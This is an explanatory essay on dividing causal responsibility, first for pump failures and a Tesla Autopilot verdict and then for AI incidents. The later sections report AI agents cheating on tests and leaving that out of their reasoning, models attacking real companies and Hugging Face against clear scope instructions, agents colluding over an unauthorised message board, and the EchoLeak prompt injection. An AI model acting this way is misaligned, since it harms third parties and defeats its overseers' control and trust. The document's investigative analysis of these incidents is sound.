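Four failure rates describe pumps in general, but an investigator usually has to explain why one pump seized. *Apportioning Causal Responsibility of Two Risk Factors for an Adverse Outcome* (Luo, Deng and colleagues, June 2026) presents a method for single cases like this. Its example is a worker who smoked, was exposed to asbestos and developed lung cancer.

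Each case has a hidden *causal type*, meaning what would have happened to it under each of the four combinations. One pump with both faults might have seized only because it had both, while another might have had such a bad bearing that it would have seized under any rule. The paper divides responsibility separately for each type. In the simplest version, called the active-only rule, a fault that was solely responsible takes 100%, two active faults take 50% each, and a fault that made no difference takes nothing. A fault's overall share is its average share across the types, weighted by the probability of each type given that the pump seized.

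Applied to the firm's pumps, the method gives this:

| This pump would have seized | Equipment | Doctrine | Proportion of the seized pumps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only with both faults | 50% | 50% | 85% to 90% |
| Whenever it had the equipment fault | 100% | 0% | 0% to 5% |
| Whenever it had the doctrine fault | 0% | 100% | 2.5% to 7.5% |
| With either fault | 50% | 50% | 0% to 5% |
| Anyway | 0% | 0% | 2.5% |

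The last column contains ranges because the data can't settle it. No pump can run the same month four times, so nobody observes a pump's type. In particular, the four rates don't show how many pumps would have seized with either fault alone. Yet the average shares come out exact. If one more pump in a hundred would have seized with either fault, then one fewer belongs in the "equipment" row, one fewer in the "doctrine" row, and one more in the "both" row. Equipment loses one full share and gains two halves, and so does doctrine. The unknown number cancels, which leaves these formulas, where *r* is the failure rate for each combination:

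equipment = (*r*<sub>both</sub> + *r*<sub>equipment</sub> − *r*<sub>doctrine</sub> − *r*<sub>neither</sub>) / 2*r*<sub>both</sub> = (40 + 3 − 4 − 1) / 80 = 47.5%

doctrine = (*r*<sub>both</sub> + *r*<sub>doctrine</sub> − *r*<sub>equipment</sub> − *r*<sub>neither</sub>) / 2*r*<sub>both</sub> = (40 + 4 − 3 − 1) / 80 = 50%

The remaining 2.5% (1 / 40) goes to background causes, since one pump in a hundred seizes with no fault. The other two shares are Shapley's 19 and 20 points again, now divided by all 40 points instead of the 39-point excess.

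The calculation depends on assumptions that often fail in real cases. It assumes that neither fault causes the other, which would be false if operators let the pumps run hot because the dials were unreliable. It also assumes that cases with and without each fault are otherwise comparable, which would be false if the factories with a lax temperature rule were also the ones that forgot the oil. Finally, it assumes that neither fault ever prevents a failure. This was false for the Mark 14 torpedo, because running too deep occasionally prevented a dud.

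Even where all this holds, somebody has to choose how to divide responsibility within each type. Luo and colleagues applied four ways of dividing it to Norwegian lung cancer data. The risk of lung cancer was 0.12% with neither smoking nor asbestos exposure, 0.95% with smoking alone, 0.67% with asbestos alone and 4.51% with both.

| Rule | Smoking | Asbestos | Background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active-only | 51.8% | 45.6% | 2.7% |
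| Larger share for background | 32.6% | 30.1% | 37.4% |
| Harsher on smoking | 61.2% to 62.4% | 35.2% to 36.5% | 2.4% |
| Harsher on the workplace | 40.2% to 41.4% | 56.2% to 57.4% | 2.4% |

The harsher rules give ranges because the unknown number no longer cancels out. The ranges are narrow, so the lack of data matters much less than the choice of rule, which determines whether smoking or asbestos counts as the main cause. The paper leaves that choice to experts in the relevant field.

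The method is more useful when one factor causes most of the damage on its own. Luo and colleagues used invented figures in which asbestos alone carried a 4% risk. Even the rule that counted more heavily against smoking then gave it only about a third of the responsibility, and asbestos had the larger share under all four rules. An investigator can run the same check by calculating the shares under several rules and naming a main cause only if it has the largest share under every reasonable rule.

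### How a jury reached 67 and 33

Courts have to decide on shares even when the evidence supports several rules for dividing responsibility. Under *comparative fault*, jurors divide 100% among those whose fault contributed to the harm, and the court uses the percentages to work out who pays. *Benavides v. Tesla* is a recent example in which both a machine and its user were at issue.

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot, a system that helps steer and control speed but needs the driver's constant attention. He dropped his phone and bent to look for it. According to The Daily Record's *Judge upholds $243M verdict against Tesla over fatal Autopilot crash* (2026), the car went through an intersection at about 62 miles an hour and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon and badly injured Dillon Angulo, who were both standing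 beside the SUV.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), which argues for Tesla, lists three things the plaintiffs said the car lacked: a block on using Autopilot on that kind of road, a camera to check that the driver was watching, and automatic braking for hazards outside the lane. Tesla blamed the driver, McGee. In August 2025 the jury assigned 67% of the responsibility to McGee and 33% to Tesla.

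Reuters (2025) reported compensatory damages of $129 million. Tesla's third of that is about $42.6 million. McGee had already settled with the plaintiffs and was not a defendant, so the verdict does not require him to pay the other two-thirds. The jury also awarded $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla, which brings Tesla's total to about $243 million.

The jury's figures of 67% for McGee and 33% for Tesla are judgments about fault. The jurors compared how badly each party had behaved and how closely that behaviour was connected with the harm. They had no crash rates to calculate from, so the 33% does not mean that better design would prevent a third of such crashes. Nor does the 67% measure how much difference McGee's distraction made. Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) calls the distraction a but-for cause, meaning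 that an attentive driver would have avoided the crash. If the plaintiffs were right about the design, a car with the missing features would have avoided it too, so either change alone would have been enough.

The percentages also divide responsibility between parties rather than between equipment and doctrine. Tesla's share could cover both the car's design and what the company told drivers, since the plaintiffs attacked the name "Autopilot" as misleading, and this makes the two shares hard to separate. The plaintiffs say in their answer to Tesla's appeal that Tesla's claims misled McGee about how safe the feature was (Curley, 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*). If so, Tesla caused some of the carelessness behind his 67%, and the case would fail the condition that neither factor may cause the other.

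The legal effect of a percentage share depends on local law. Most people killed in crashes involving Autopilot have been the drivers, and Marquette University Law School notes that a driver found 67% responsible would recover nothing in most American states. In the others, he could typically claim about a third of his loss. Under English law, liability can differ even more from the statistical share. In *Sienkiewicz v. Greif* (2011), which Luo and colleagues discuss, asbestos at work had raised a claimant's risk of a fatal cancer to about 1.18 times the risk from asbestos in the general environment. The workplace therefore accounted for about 15% of the total risk (0.18 / 1.18), but the UK Supreme Court held the employer fully liable because the workplace exposure had materially increased the risk.

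The dispute over punitive damages in *Benavides* is partly about what Tesla's 33% share means. The Washington Legal Foundation, which supports Tesla, argues in *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) that a jury which found the driver mainly responsible had no legal basis for a $200 million punishment. This confuses a comparison between two parties with an assessment of one of them. A company may have behaved very badly and still have a smaller share than a driver who behaved worse. Tesla's supporters have stronger objections, such as the Chamber's argument that Florida law doesn't allow punitive damages against a maker whose product met all the industry's standards. The Chamber also complains that the punitive award is almost five times the compensation. That is true of the $42.6 million in compensation Tesla has to pay, but the award is only about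 one and a half times the full $129 million.

The trial judge, Beth Bloom, upheld the verdict in February 2026. Tesla appealed to the federal Eleventh Circuit, arguing that McGee's recklessness caused the crash and that the car had no defect (Curley 2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*). The appeal was still pending in the autumn of 2026.

### Choosing what to change

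A jury's decision to give a driver 67% of the blame is not a good reason to spend 67% of a safety budget on drivers. Other drivers will drop their phones even if McGee, as may happen, never does so again. A camera that detects when this happens would work for all of them, though such features have drawbacks. The Chamber warns that a car that brakes for objects outside its lane will sometimes brake unnecessarily and be hit from behind.

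The choice of remedy depends on what each change would cost, how soon it would take effect and how reliably it would work. Suppose the firm has 1,000 pumps with both faults. Restoring the old temperature limit costs almost nothing, but experience suggests only four in five factories will follow it. Sound bearings cost £300 a pump and take three months to arrive.

| Remedy | Cost | Ready | Seizures a month |
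|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 400 |
| Restore the limit | Almost nothing | Tomorrow | 104 |
| Fit sound bearings | £300,000 | In three months | 40 |
| Do both | £300,000 | In three months | 16 |

Shapley's rule gave doctrine the slightly larger share, but the bearings are the better permanent remedy because they work whether or not anyone obeys the limit. The firm should still restore the limit tomorrow, because waiting three months for the bearings without it would mean about 1,200 seizures, compared with 312 if it were in force.

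Whether to buy the bearings as well depends on how far people follow the rule. If each seizure costs £1,000, the bearings would save another £88,000 a month and pay for themselves in about three and a half months. If every factory followed the rule, there would be only 30 seizures a month without the bearings. The bearings would prevent 20 of those and take 15 months to pay for themselves. When two faults interact this strongly, the first repair brings most of the benefit, so the second seems hardly worth the money.

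Real cases show the same trade-off between speed and reliability. Five days before the corrected software reached Dhahran, the Patriot Project Office could have told crews to restart regularly. But quick changes to procedure rely on people carrying them out under pressure, and the Ethiopian Airlines crew could not complete the checklist that Boeing had recommended after the Lion Air crash.

Engineers tend to think of new parts and managers of new rules, so a checklist helps both to consider remedies they might overlook. The US military uses one called DOTmLPF-P when its forces lack some ability they need, to see whether they can manage without developing new equipment. Applied to the pumps, it might look like this:

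| Heading | Possible change |
|---|---|
| Doctrine | Stop the pump at 80°C |
| Organization | Put one person in charge of all the pumps at night |
| Training | Practise clearing a blocked inlet |
| materiel | Fit a cut-out that is already on the market |
| Leadership and education | Teach foremen to check the temperature logs |
| Personnel | Add a second operator to the night shift |
| Facilities | Move the goods out of the cellar |
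| Policy | Let operators stop a pump without asking permission |

The small *m* stands for existing equipment, which the forces can buy more of or use differently. The checklist uses "doctrine" more narrowly than investigators do when they contrast doctrine with equipment. The investigators' sense also includes training and much of what the list puts under organization and policy. Some of the cheapest remedies deal with neither fault. For example, moving the goods upstairs doesn't stop the pumps from seizing, but it greatly reduces the harm done when the cellar floods.

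## Separating an AI model from the way it is deployed

The pump's maker delivered it on a particular day, and the factory was responsible for any setting that changed afterwards. AI systems rarely have such a clear handover. The company that trained the model often runs it on its own computers, writes some of its instructions, and changes the model and those instructions from week to week, while the customer adds more instructions and connects the model to other software.

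Suppose a shop uses an AI agent to answer customers' emails and pay refunds. A customer asks for her money back on a £40 kettle, and the agent pays her £4,000. The shop blames the model, and the company that trained it blames the shop's setup.

### The layers of a deployed system

Several layers lie between the trained network and the shop's bank account:

| Layer | Its part in the refund | Closest to |
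|---|---|---|
| Model | The trained network, which produces text, including requests to use a tool | Equipment |
| Serving software | Runs the model and picks each word from the probabilities it calculates | Equipment |
| System prompt | Standing instructions, such as a rule never to refund more than the price paid | Doctrine, unless it comes with the product |
| Harness | Passes emails to the model, stores its memory and carries out its requests | Equipment, but its settings are doctrine |
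| Tools and permissions | The payment system, and the largest sum the agent may pay unaided | The tools are equipment, the permissions doctrine |
| Monitoring | Flags odd payments for somebody to check | The software is equipment, the rules for responding doctrine |
| Human review | A clerk approves large refunds | Doctrine |

The doctrine in this table makes up the system's *deployment practice*: its harness settings, system prompt, permissions, monitoring rules and rules for human review.

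The system prompt is the hardest layer to classify. If the shop wrote the rule about refunds, the rule is doctrine. If the shop bought a finished refund agent and cannot see or edit the prompt, the same rule is part of the equipment. Ezell and colleagues give an example from May 2025, when a change to the system prompt of xAI's chatbot Grok directed it to give a particular answer on a political topic. Grok then brought up an alleged white genocide in South Africa in unrelated conversations. For users, the product was faulty, but xAI's engineers could fix it by deleting the instruction, without retraining the model. An investigator should therefore record who wrote each instruction, who could have changed it and when it took effect.

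If an agent pays a large refund that its prompt clearly forbids, it makes more sense to treat the failure as the equipment's behaviour than as a lapse in execution, even though the agent is doing work that an operator would otherwise do. Nobody can discipline a model, and every other customer who uses it gets the same tendency. Execution then covers what people did, such as a clerk approving an excessive refund.

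### Habits from training

Developers train many agents by scoring their attempts at tasks and adjusting the network to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. If the score for a programming task depends only on whether the program passes its tests, an agent can score as well by bypassing the tests as by writing good code. Ezell and colleagues mention an OpenAI agent whose written reasoning contained a plan to cheat in an evaluation by skipping the tests.

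This habit does little harm in a sealed exercise. It causes trouble when somebody gives the same model wide permissions and a task it can't finish by permitted means. The developer can say that the model caused no damage until the customer gave it those permissions, and the customer can say that a better model would have stopped and reported the problem. The harm may require both the habit and the setting, in which case it results from an interaction between them.

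Tracing a model's behavior to its source is difficult even for the developer. In April 2025, an update made OpenAI's GPT-4o excessively flattering. OpenAI suspected several changes to the model's training, which had each looked beneficial alone but may have caused the flattery in combination.

Anthropic had a similar difficulty after its Claude models broke into real companies' systems during security exercises that should have had no internet connection. One model had repeatedly explained away evidence that its surroundings were real. Anthropic looked for the source of this biased reasoning in its training data and found examples in transcripts of training runs. But these did not become more common as training went on, which suggests that the training exercises were not directly rewarding the reasoning. Anthropic found no single root cause, but adding more training exercises designed to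 teach good conduct reduced the behaviour.

### Models and harnesses made for each other

According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the company tunes its harness to each new model before release, because each model behaves slightly differently. A developer can also train a model inside the harness it plans to sell, so that the model learns that harness's commands. This improves the product but makes it harder to interpret tests that swap in a different model or harness.

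In this invented example, two companies each sell a model with a harness, and the table gives the share of tasks that each combination completes:

| | Harness A | Harness B |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90% | 70% |
| Model B | 66% | 88% |

A model may complete fewer tasks in a harness built for another model. For example, model A might complete 90% of tasks in harness A, and model B almost as many in harness B, but model B only 66% in harness A and model A only 70% in harness B. A customer who switched only the model would wrongly blame model B for the drop, and one who switched only the harness would wrongly blame harness B. An investigator who swaps models should therefore test each one in the harness built for it as well as in the harness from the incident.

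### Runs that differ

The pump with a cracked bearing would probably seize again if somebody restarted it. But an AI agent given the same task twice may do different things, because the serving software picks each word partly at random from those the model rates as likely. An agent can write many thousands of words in one run, and a different word near the start may lead it to a different plan.

AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, ran one security challenge 122 times across several models. In 10 of those runs, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations on the live internet. Anyone who checked only one run, chosen at random, would have had a 92% chance of seeing none of this. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions AISI catalogued. This suggests that the model was at fault, but calculating how much more often Mythos 5 misbehaved would require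 knowing how many runs each model had.

### The records an investigator needs

Ezell and colleagues' framework divides each of its three categories of cause further:

| Category | Where to look | What might have gone wrong with the refund |
|---|---|---|
| System factors | Training data and feedback, learning methods, system prompt, scaffolding (the harness code) | The harness dropped a decimal point, so 40.00 became 4000 |
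| Contextual factors | Definition of the task, tools, information | The payment tool expected pounds, but its instructions did not say so |
| Cognitive errors | Observation, understanding, decision-making, action | The agent converted £40 to 4,000 pence and entered 4000 |

The last two rows can describe the same refund. In the framework, cognitive errors are the most immediate causes of an incident, but they arise from the other factors, so an investigator who finds that the agent used the wrong unit still has to ask why. Ambiguous instructions would suggest that the tool was at fault. If the instructions clearly asked for pounds, the model is more likely to be at fault. The term "cognitive error" doesn't assume that the agent has a humanlike mind.

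To choose between these explanations, the investigator needs logs from each component. If the shop's order database returned 40.00 and the model received 4000, the harness is at fault. A log of the model alone would show only that it received 4000 and paid 4000. Ezell and colleagues recommend keeping three groups of records:

- activity logs, with the prompts, outside information, written reasoning and actions, and the inputs and outputs of the harness;
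- system documentation, including the exact version of the model, its settings and a log of changes;
- tool information, including what each tool allowed the agent to do, its state before and after, and any errors.

The model's written reasoning can help with all three categories of cause, but it does not always accurately describe how the model reached its answer. AISI found that models which cheated in its tests often did not mention the cheating in their reasoning, and did not reliably report it when asked. An investigator can question a model as she would an operator, but she should check its answers against the logs.

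Without these records, Ezell and colleagues could only partly explain EchoLeak, a vulnerability researchers found in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant. An email with hidden instructions could make Copilot reveal confidential data. Public information showed that Copilot's filters had failed to stop the attack, but not whether the model had mistaken the hidden commands for a user's request or had recognized them as malicious and obeyed anyway. Better separation of emails from instructions might fix the first problem, while the second would require changing how the model responds to commands it recognizes as hostile.

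The records may also disappear. Ezell and colleagues reported in 2025 that Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a breach of its usage policies. Anthropic and OpenAI had agreed to store nothing for some approved customers. A shop that discovers the refund in its annual accounts may therefore be too late to get the developer's logs. If the developer has also withdrawn that version of the model, nobody can rerun the case.

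### Replaying the case

If the records survive, an investigator can restart the agent from the middle of the incident. Anthropic used this method on its security exercises. Its staff cut a transcript at a chosen point, let the model continue from there many times, and counted how often it took the action in question. Then they edited the evidence in the transcript and counted again. In the longer replays, another Claude model supplied the tool outputs.

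One of the runs involved an unreleased research model that had been attacking a company's systems. It stopped after it noticed that the company was real. Someone who read only that transcript could easily credit the model with restraint, but in the replays it seldom stopped:

| Change to the transcript | Replays that stopped within ten actions |
|---|---|
| None | 5.5% |
| Company's name and other details made to look fake | 0% |
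| Neutral text added to the model's reasoning | 14% |
| Text added saying the surroundings were simulated | 0% |
| Text added saying the surroundings were real | 100% |

These results suggest that the evidence of a real company mattered, since the model never stopped without it. They also show that the original run had a lucky ending. The neutral text is a useful control because adding it to the reasoning raised the rate from 5.5% to 14%. Without this control, an investigator would wrongly attribute some of the effect of adding any sentence to the content of the other added sentences.

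A 5.5% chance of stopping within ten actions doesn't necessarily mean that the model would have carried on for long. If it had an independent 5.5% chance of stopping in each set of ten actions, it would stop within 100 actions about 43% of the time (1 − 0.945¹⁰). But if a run that has continued once is more likely to continue again, it might never stop. Anthropic doesn't know which is closer to the truth.

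A replay's simulated replies may also differ from what the real tools would have returned. A replay that starts halfway through contains the model's earlier misconduct, and the model may just be continuing it. Anthropic used AI models to grade most of the results, and its staff could not check every grade. It is therefore more confident in differences between conditions than in any single rate, because a grader that is too strict will usually be too strict in both conditions.

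A model may also behave differently if it detects that it is being tested. AISI put an open-source agent called OpenClaw in a sandbox, a sealed-off test environment, and tried to keep the agent from finding out where it was. The agent still identified the institute by name.

### Swapping the setup and swapping the model

The two-by-two test also works for a model and its setup, but because runs vary, the investigator has to repeat each combination many times and compare failure rates.

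Anthropic's work on Mythos 5 includes a simple change of setup. In replays from points near a harmful action, researchers inserted a message telling the model to leave alone any system that its task did not name. They varied how many turns of the model's own work came between the message and the action:

| Turns since the reminder | Replays that stopped |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 1 | 55% |
| 2 | 45% |
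| 3 | 40% |
| No reminder | 0% |

The instruction made a large difference, so whoever set up the exercise could have reduced the danger by stating the limits. But the instruction's effect fell by more than half within three turns, and the runs in Anthropic's incidents lasted 10 hours or more. A deployer who writes a clear rule at the start of a long task can reasonably expect the model to follow it to the end. If the model follows it only when somebody keeps repeating it, much of the fault lies with the model.

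For the opposite test, Anthropic tried other models in a simulated copy of the Mythos 5 exercise. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Changing the model therefore made a large difference when the setup stayed the same. The 30% rate suggests that the setup was still dangerous with the newer models, although Anthropic is unsure how well its simulation predicts behaviour outside it.

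Swapping one model for another can also fail to reveal a fault that both share. If both developers rewarded the same bad habit in training, the swap changes little, and an investigator may wrongly blame the setup. The same would happen if she replaced a pump with another that had the same poor-quality bearing.

### How many runs it takes

Suppose one model misbehaves in 6% of runs and another in 29%. If an investigator runs each model once, there is a 67% chance that neither will misbehave (0.94 × 0.71), in which case she will learn almost nothing. There is also a 4% chance that only the better model will misbehave (0.06 × 0.71).

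A standard formula gives the number of runs needed for each model:

*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two rates. The number 7.85 comes from accepting a 5% risk of finding a difference where none exists, and asking for an 80% chance of detecting a real one. For 6% and 29%:

*n* = 7.85 × (0.0564 + 0.2059) / 0.0529 = 38.9

So the investigator needs at least 39 runs of each model. The formula gives a slightly low number when one of the counts is small, and a common correction raises it to about 50. With 50 runs each, she would expect about three incidents from one model and 14 or 15 from the other.

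Smaller differences take far more work. The Decoder, a news site, reported how often five models cheated in AISI's security tests by taking shortcuts or doing things the rules prohibited. The rates were 14.1% for GPT-5.4 (67 of 475 runs), 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 11.4% for GPT-5.5, 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview. The formula gives these requirements:

| Rates to tell apart | Runs needed for each model |
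|---|---|
| 6% and 29% | 39 |
| 7.8% and 14.1% | 382 |
| 12.6% and 14.1% | About 8,100 |

If AISI ran all five models about as often as GPT-5.4, the gap between the highest and lowest rates is probably real. The order of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6 Sol could easily be due to chance.

The formula also assumes that the runs are independent. Running ten tasks five times each gives 50 runs, but if one badly written task causes most of the misconduct, those runs contain less information than 50 independent ones. The investigator can reduce this problem by giving both models the same tasks and comparing their results on each task.

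### GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol under one setup

In September 2026, AISI published a comparison of this kind for OpenAI's models. In a simulation with OpenAI's protective classifiers switched off, GPT-6 Astra completed an unsanctioned supply-chain attack (tampering with software that other people rely on) in 29.2% of runs. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports rates of 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for GPT-5.5.

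If AISI ran Astra and Sol equally often, it must have run each at least 48 times to get both percentages. With 48 runs each, Astra would have attacked 14 times and Sol three times, and chance alone would produce a gap that large less than 1% of the time. The change of model therefore probably caused the difference.

How much of Astra's 29.2% attack rate is attributed to the model depends on which alternative it is compared with. Replacing Astra with Sol would have prevented 78% of the attacks (22.9 of the 29.2 percentage points), and replacing it with GPT-5.5 would have prevented all of them. A setup that made the attack impossible would also have prevented all of them, so none of these percentages is the model's share of a fixed total.

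The fair substitute for the pump was one that met the specification. An older AI model is a poorer standard because it may be faulty too. If a developer's rule is that its model must never attack anything outside the task, Sol also breaks the rule, at a rate of 6.3%, and Astra's whole rate counts against the model, not just the excess over Sol's. If the developer has stated no limit, the comparison shows that Astra is worse than Sol in this setting, but not what a customer was entitled to expect.

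A lower rate can also reflect less skill. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* describes another AISI test, in which models had to break into a simulated company network. Astra succeeded in all 11 of its completed runs and GPT-6.2 Astra in all 12, but Sol never succeeded. If Sol sometimes starts a supply-chain attack and can't finish it, a count of completed attacks makes it look better behaved than it is. In AISI's summary of the September comparison, attack activity in general was also more frequent with Astra, so skill is unlikely to be the whole explanation. An investigator can separate a model's skill from its tendency to attack by counting attempts as well as completed attacks.

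The gap between two models may also change with the setting. GPT-5.5 completed no supply-chain attacks and Sol completed some, but their rates in AISI's cheating tests were almost the same, at 11.4% and 12.6%. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a lack of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable across settings. A model's rate in one setting may likewise be a poor guide to its rate in another, so an investigator should run the swap in the setting where the incident happened.

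### Faults that looked like a worse model

In August 2025 users began to complain that Claude's answers had got worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) attributes the complaints to the serving software alone:

| Fault | What users could see | Extent |
|---|---|---|
| Routing error | Worse answers, because short requests went to servers set up for very long ones | 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at first, 16% in the worst hour |
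| Wrong setting on some servers | Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, or obvious errors in code | Three models, for up to nine days |
| Compiler error | The most probable word sometimes disappeared from the choice | Confirmed for Claude Haiku 3.5, suspected for two other models |

The routing error affected some users more than others, because once a request had gone to the wrong server, the same user's later requests tended to go there too. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, during the affected period had at least one message sent to the wrong server. A user who got several bad answers in a row could reasonably conclude that the model had changed, while a colleague using the same model saw nothing unusual.

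The compiler error is another case of masking. In December 2024 engineers noticed that the software occasionally dropped the most probable word, and added a workaround. In August 2025 they corrected what they took to be the cause and removed the workaround. This exposed a deeper fault that the workaround had been hiding, in a shortcut for finding the most probable words. The fault appeared or disappeared depending on unrelated operations and on whether debugging tools were running, so the same request could succeed once and then fail.

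Anthropic's usual tests missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes and still completes the task. Privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read. Amazon and Google offer Claude to their customers too, and comparing the platforms would have pointed to the serving software, because the model stays the same while the setup changes. Misrouting peaked at 16% of Sonnet 4 requests on Anthropic's service and 0.18% on Amazon's, and the other two faults did not reach outside platforms.

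A similar wave of complaints in spring 2026 led Anthropic to the harness. Anthropic identified three changes that affected Claude Code and two related products:

- On 4 March it lowered the default amount of reasoning from high to medium, to shorten long waits. It reversed this on 7 April.
- On 26 March it released a change that should have cleared old reasoning once when a user returned to an idle session. A bug cleared it on every later turn, so Claude became forgetful and repetitive. The fix came on 10 April.
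- On 16 April it added a line to the system prompt that limited the length of Claude's messages. It removed the line four days later.

Customers who called the models directly from their own software, without this harness, were unaffected, which is good evidence that the models had not deteriorated. This was less obvious at the time because each change affected different users on different dates, and together the changes looked like a general decline. Anthropic's staff also could not reproduce the complaints at first. An unrelated change in how Claude Code displayed reasoning hid the bug in most sessions, even when staff tested the public version.

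Several weeks of testing had found nothing wrong with the line about length. Engineers found its effect by running a wider set of tests and removing lines from the prompt to measure what each one did. One test showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic had added the line because Opus 4.7 writes at length, but the line also made the older Opus 4.6 worse. The harm came from the line in combination with other changes to the prompt, so testing the line alone might have underestimated the harm.

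The reasoning setting is harder to classify. Users could raise it themselves, and Anthropic added notices to remind them, but most left it at medium. For those users, the default was part of the equipment. Most people reasonably assume that the default suits ordinary work, so it would be unfair to say these users chose a weak setting.

In both cases the maker investigated its own product, as the Navy's torpedo station had done. Anthropic could less easily blame others, since it owned the model, the serving software and the harness. But it had an interest in showing that it had not secretly made its models worse to save money. Outsiders can't fully check whether it had without access to its servers.

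### Letting a model find the fault

Reading an agent's logs takes so long that researchers have tried to automate it. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) compiled Who&When, a set of 184 annotated failures from 127 systems in which several AI agents work together. The agents had to answer practical questions with tools such as a web browser. The researchers asked language models to find the agent and the step responsible for each failure.

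The researchers defined the responsible step with a but-for test. A mistake is *decisive* if correcting it, and adjusting the later steps to match, would turn the failure into a success. When several mistakes meet this test, the failure is assigned to the earliest. Choosing the earliest is a convention, like the rules of a scoring conference. If one agent gives a wrong date and another skips a routine check that would have caught it, correcting either mistake might save the task, but the rule assigns the failure only to the agent that gave the date.

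Three experts labelled the failures by hand, which took about 84 hours, or roughly 27 minutes per failure. They were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels before discussing them, so the labels treated as correct answers involve some judgment.

Zhang and colleagues then tried three ways of using a language model as the investigator. The model read the whole log at once, went through it step by step until it found a mistake, or repeatedly chose which half of the remaining log contained the mistake. The best accuracy was 53.5% for identifying the agent and 14.2% for identifying the step, and some methods did worse than random guessing. On the hand-designed system, the best method found the right step in only 8.77% of cases.

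Repeatedly halving the log is efficient, but later choices can't correct a wrong one. A 64-step log takes six choices, so an investigator who gets each one right 80% of the time will reach the correct step about 26% of the time (0.8⁶).

The benchmark used models from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may well do better. But even a more accurate model wouldn't show whether a failure came from the model an agent ran on or from the way that model was deployed. In the algorithm-generated systems, every agent ran on the same model, GPT-4o, and the agents differed in their names, instructions and tools. An investigator who finds that the "web search agent" made the decisive mistake knows where to look, but she must still change that agent's instructions, and then its model, and rerun the task enough times to see which change matters.

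## Three AI incidents worked through

Researchers can rerun a benchmark task as often as they like, but after a real incident the developer may have cut off access to the model or kept the logs private. Investigators therefore often have to divide responsibility without some of the tests. This was true of three incidents in 2025 and 2026, though the companies involved published very different amounts of evidence.

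### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well its models could attack software. In its test, ExploitGym, an agent is given a program with a known vulnerability and must exploit the vulnerability to retrieve a piece of text called a flag. OpenAI meant the agents to work alone and without internet access. But about 1,200 of them communicated through an improvised message board, and about 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents broke into parts of Hugging Face's production systems between 11 and 13 July.

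On 26 August, OpenAI published a technical report and a shorter account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, published its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) the same day. It carried out the investigation with Redwood Research, which works on AI safety.

METR estimated that about 95% of the attacking agents ran on an internal research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use. OpenAI had trained the internal model to be persistent and to work with other agents, and did not intend to release it.

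OpenAI built both models, chose their settings and ran the test, so it is mostly responsible, however one divides the causes. The division still matters for choosing a remedy. If the model was at fault, the next model may do the same even in a better-run test. If the test was at fault, retraining the model will not make the next test safe.

### The evidence against the model

After the attack, OpenAI reviewed the written reasoning from earlier training. Cheating had become more common over the training runs that contributed to the internal model, and attempts to probe and exploit the surrounding computer system had also become more common in one of those runs. In one exercise, an agent had to give a social media post a particular update time, but its interface had no way to do this. The agent found an unauthorised way, and the training rewarded it. In one run, the overall rate of unauthorised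 messages between agents stayed about the same, but the rate of more serious ones, such as those passing on data, rose sharply.

These trends are consistent with training having rewarded a bad habit. OpenAI had tuned its review to find this sort of behaviour, which affects how many cases it found but probably has less effect on whether cases increased during a run. The trends don't show how much the habit contributed to the attack. Measuring that would require running the same test on a second model trained without those rewards.

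The agents' instructions are also evidence that the model was at fault. According to METR, the instructions made clear that an agent should use only the specified vulnerability, and many agents acknowledged in their reasoning that the attack was out of scope. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." When an agent disregards a clear instruction, the equipment is at fault, unless something else in the setup overrode the instruction.

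OpenAI quotes some agents that "walked away", including one that called the attack "clearly unethical". But METR looked at 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack began, and found that over 90% quickly joined in.

If 90% of human operators had done the same thing, the substitution test would suggest that the situation was to blame. But nearly all these agents were copies of one model, so they shared its habits as well as their situation, and either could explain why they acted alike. The few agents that declined show that the setup did not force every agent to attack, but they are weak evidence that the model was usually restrained.

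The agents weren't independent either. OpenAI describes one that hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's system until another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. The 90% applies only to agents that were already using an unauthorised channel. METR reports that OpenAI launched at least tens of thousands of agents. If there were 20,000, only 6% used the board.

A comparison between the two models is more useful. OpenAI ran a simple search for agents that had used the main board and gave METR the transcripts, 1,074 from the internal model and 122 from Sol. Dividing the roughly 700 attackers by METR's percentages gives this estimate:

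| Model | Agents on the board | Agents in the attack | Share that attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal model | 1,074 | About 665 | 62% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 122 | About 35 | 29% |

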